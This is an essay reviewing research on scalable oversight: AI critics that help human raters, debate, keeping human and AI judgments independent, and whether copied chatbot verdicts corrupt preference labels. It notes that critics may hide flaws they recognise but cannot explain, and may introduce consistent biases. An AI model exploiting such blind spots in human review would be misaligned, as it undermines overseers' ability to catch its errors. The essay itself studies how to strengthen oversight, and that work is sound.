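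Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is to have a model point out flaws for the rater to consider. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They gave labelers long passages with summaries and asked them to list everything wrong with each summary. Some labelers also saw eight criticisms from a language model and could adopt any of them with a click.

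To test the help, the researchers had other labelers write misleading summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the help did not simply produce more bad criticisms.

The model that wrote the criticisms had also written some of the other summaries. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models can recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it, and saw no evidence that this gap was smaller in larger models. A rater who relies on such a model's criticisms won't learn about those flaws.

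In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) later trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, so they knew which bugs were there. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per program. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, which suggests that their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

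The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where it found a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without any criticism, the figure was 6%. Persuasion could explain part of this gap, because nobody had planted these flaws and the contractors read the critic's case before deciding. The comparison is also uneven because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse.

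Both OpenAI experiments used models that are now far out of date, but more recent work also finds that AI assistance can improve human review. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for checking debt claims that courts may grant because the defendant hasn't responded. For each legal requirement, it recommends an answer and quotes the relevant parts of the case file. In a trial with 66 law students, reviewers with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than reviewers without it. On requirements that called for a lot of searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%. A court would have little reason to give up these gains just to keep the reviewers' mistakes different from the software's.

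### Do people with AI help beat the AI alone?

People working with AI usually don't outperform whichever of the two is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The losses occurred in tasks that involved making decisions, as rating does, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

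The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the same analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were stronger but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Crowdworkers benefited less than other people. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this link is exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the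 data, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

These results support giving people help on tasks they do badly alone. But if the AI is better than the raters, showing them its answers will on average produce worse labels than using those answers directly, so anyone who cares only about accuracy should drop the raters. The remaining reason to pay raters is that they sometimes know or notice something the AI doesn't, and they stop contributing this when they copy its answers.

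Recchia and colleagues found a hint of this when they reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment in which people talking with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the success could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. This is the selective copying that did no harm in the worked example. It works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

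### Keeping the two judgments apart

The most direct way to protect a rater's contribution is to hide the AI's answer from her and combine the two judgments afterwards. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. Measured against labels from a more careful group of people, an AI model with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority of the human raters was right on 80.6%.

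The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as the AI's confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The human raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because their mistakes were not all on the same sentences as the AI's.

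People may find it hard to combine an AI's judgment with their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters nine kinds of help with the sentences the AI was unsure about. One group saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

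Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, with 86% accuracy, but significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Showing only evidence was the one form of help that improved overall accuracy. When a majority vote of raters shown only evidence decided the doubtful sentences, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%.

We can estimate from these figures how much information a rater's label adds to the AI's verdict. On the doubtful sentences, an unaided rater's label adds 0.08 or 0.09 bits, depending on which of the paper's baseline figures we use. A label from a rater who has seen the evidence adds about 0.14 bits. The right kind of help can therefore make a label more accurate and more informative.

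In a later round, when the raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Their individual accuracy without help over the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and help that included the verdict and the AI's confidence now made them less accurate. A collector would need to keep a group of raters unassisted to notice such a change. The court assistant showed evidence and a recommendation together, so it's unclear whether the quotations alone would have been enough for it to succeed.

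A critique that gives no verdict can still make raters' opinions more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four human participants scored a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 based on the same AI critique. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish a general effect, but anyone collecting ratings should check whether raters' opinions converge when they are all offered the same critique.

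Showing people arguments for both answers seems to make them defer less to the chatbot, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is mixed. In the experiment with law, medicine and Lojban, half the participants read the chatbot's arguments for each answer before talking to it. They moved less towards its preferred answer and were more accurate where it was wrong, though the second result came from an exploratory analysis. Overall they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues also tried opposing arguments, which neither helped nor hurt.

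Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their participants read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The experiment was designed so that about half the participants would hold a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Weighted votes among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

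### Answering first, or using another model

In both experiments on arguments, people recorded their own answer before receiving any help, but this didn't stop them from following the AI. On average, Recchia and colleagues' participants gave the chatbot's answer a 53% chance of being right before talking to the chatbot and an 81% chance afterward. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the chatbot's 75%.

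Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's view first, so neither shows whether the order matters. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide first could reduce over-reliance on AI. Whoever collects the judgments at least has the answers people gave before seeing the AI's view, but those answers are of little use where they are right only 55% of the time.

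A collector could also give raters help from a different model than the one they are judging. None of these experiments compared a related helper with an unrelated one, so the evidence is indirect. Kohli found that the errors of models from different companies overlap almost as much as those of models from the same company, which suggests that changing the helper would do less than changing what it shows.

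### Was human judgment ever independent?

Raters share a language and a culture, and language models learned from what people wrote. Many people also talk to chatbots every day. A rater in a test centre without her phone may still judge summaries by standards she picked up from ChatGPT last month. On this view, her unaided label still copies a chatbot's standards, only after a longer delay, and separating assisted from unassisted raters only makes the labels look independent.

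This objection is weak because independence comes in degrees. Suppose the rater in the worked example shares some of the model's habits, so that working alone she is right on 75% of the pairs it gets right and on only 50% of those it gets wrong. She is still right 70% of the time, but her label now adds 0.032 bits to the model's verdict, less than half the 0.077 it added before. If she then copies the model's verdict on a random half of the pairs, without anyone knowing which ones, the figure falls by more than half again, to 0.013.

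A collector can measure the overlap by comparing people's accuracy where the AI is right with their accuracy where it is wrong, as in the mammogram experiment. For Jain and colleagues' unaided raters, the difference was about 10 points on the doubtful sentences, and some of that may come from sentences that are hard for everyone. For the least experienced radiologists, who saw the AI's suggestions, the difference was 60 points. The tasks are different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to treat unaided and assisted judgments as the same thing.

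The effect of daily exposure to chatbots is harder to measure. Randomly assigning AI help doesn't reveal it, because people in both groups bring the same habits with them. A data collector could ask new raters to label items that people labelled before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and see whether agreement with chatbots has risen. Even a clear rise would be ambiguous, because today's raters may differ from the earlier ones in other ways, and some chatbots may have learned from the old labels.

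Absorbed opinions also differ from copied verdicts in that they are the person's own. If someone has come to like bullet points from years of reading chatbot answers, a developer who wants to please her still needs to know that she likes them. But if she pastes two answers into a chatbot and reports its choice, the developer learns nothing about her taste.

### What if the preference is the target?

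The argument so far has treated a label as evidence about which answer is better, but for many comparisons there may be no fact about that apart from what people prefer. If a developer wants to make answers that people like, what people like is the standard. Jain and colleagues write that human preferences define a part of the data where people are more accurate than AI by definition. A rater can't be wrong about what she prefers, so it seems to make no sense to talk about her errors or whether they are correlated with a model's.

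One can use this view to defend assisted labels. People often ask for advice before making up their minds, and a preference formed after reading a chatbot's opinion is still a preference, so the developer may have no reason to care how the labeler arrived at it.

One answer is that a label has to measure the rater's preference, and a copied label doesn't. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers must ask whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude. A constructed preference is one the rater assembles on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view, and a measurement artifact comes from a failure of measurement, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.

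Their main test is whether people give the same answer twice. In one dataset, they examined 683 pairs of nearly identical items, with both items in each pair rated by the same person on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, someone rated two wordings of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and gave one the maximum harm score and the other zero.

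Ghafouri and colleagues studied people's inconsistency, not their use of chatbots, but a verdict copied from a chatbot fits their scheme as a measurement artifact. The rater was asked for their own preference and submitted the chatbot's choice instead. Hidden assistance therefore makes the measurement less valid even if the question has no correct answer.

Copying from a chatbot would be hard to catch with a test of raters' consistency. On about two thirds of the sentences, Jain and colleagues' AI gave the same verdict in more than three quarters of its valid runs. A rater who copies from a fairly consistent chatbot may look like someone with firm opinions, while an honest rater who is torn between two answers looks unreliable. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore increase the share of copied labels.

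Some advice helps people find out what they want. If a chatbot points out that summary A omits the cycling, the rater may look again and come to prefer B. That preference is hers, although she needed help to form it. For an answer about tax law, a developer may even care more about what users would prefer once they knew which answer was correct than about their first reaction. Approved assistance could be the better way to measure these informed preferences. But the collector has to decide which kind of preference it wants, and when raters hide their use of assistance, it gets assisted preferences whether or not it wanted them. People who later use the chatbot will usually read its answers without a second chatbot telling them which is better, so their unaided reactions will often be the ones that matter.

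### Should collectors judge labels by quality alone?

These doubts support a proposal to judge raters only by the quality of their labels and let them use whatever tools they like. If the labels are good, the collector has what it paid for. Crowdworkers have long used scripts and other software to work faster. Bans are hard to enforce, and they put raters who obey them at a disadvantage.

Quality is hard to judge when raters can use AI. Gold questions and agreement with other raters both reward copying the model. A better test would measure how often a rater is right where the model is wrong, but the collector can't use the model to find those cases, and people whose judgments already follow it will tend to miss them too. If the labels are meant to capture what people prefer, the collector has to get the standard itself from people. A collector that permits AI use therefore still needs some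 labels made without it, or another standard that doesn't depend on the same models.

Allowing some chatbot use can make those labels easier to get. Workers in the Swiss experiments became less willing to admit using ChatGPT when the researchers had asked them not to use it. If raters are allowed to use a chatbot on most items and don't risk their jobs by saying so, they have less reason to hide it and less reason to use one on the few items where the collector asks for their own opinion.
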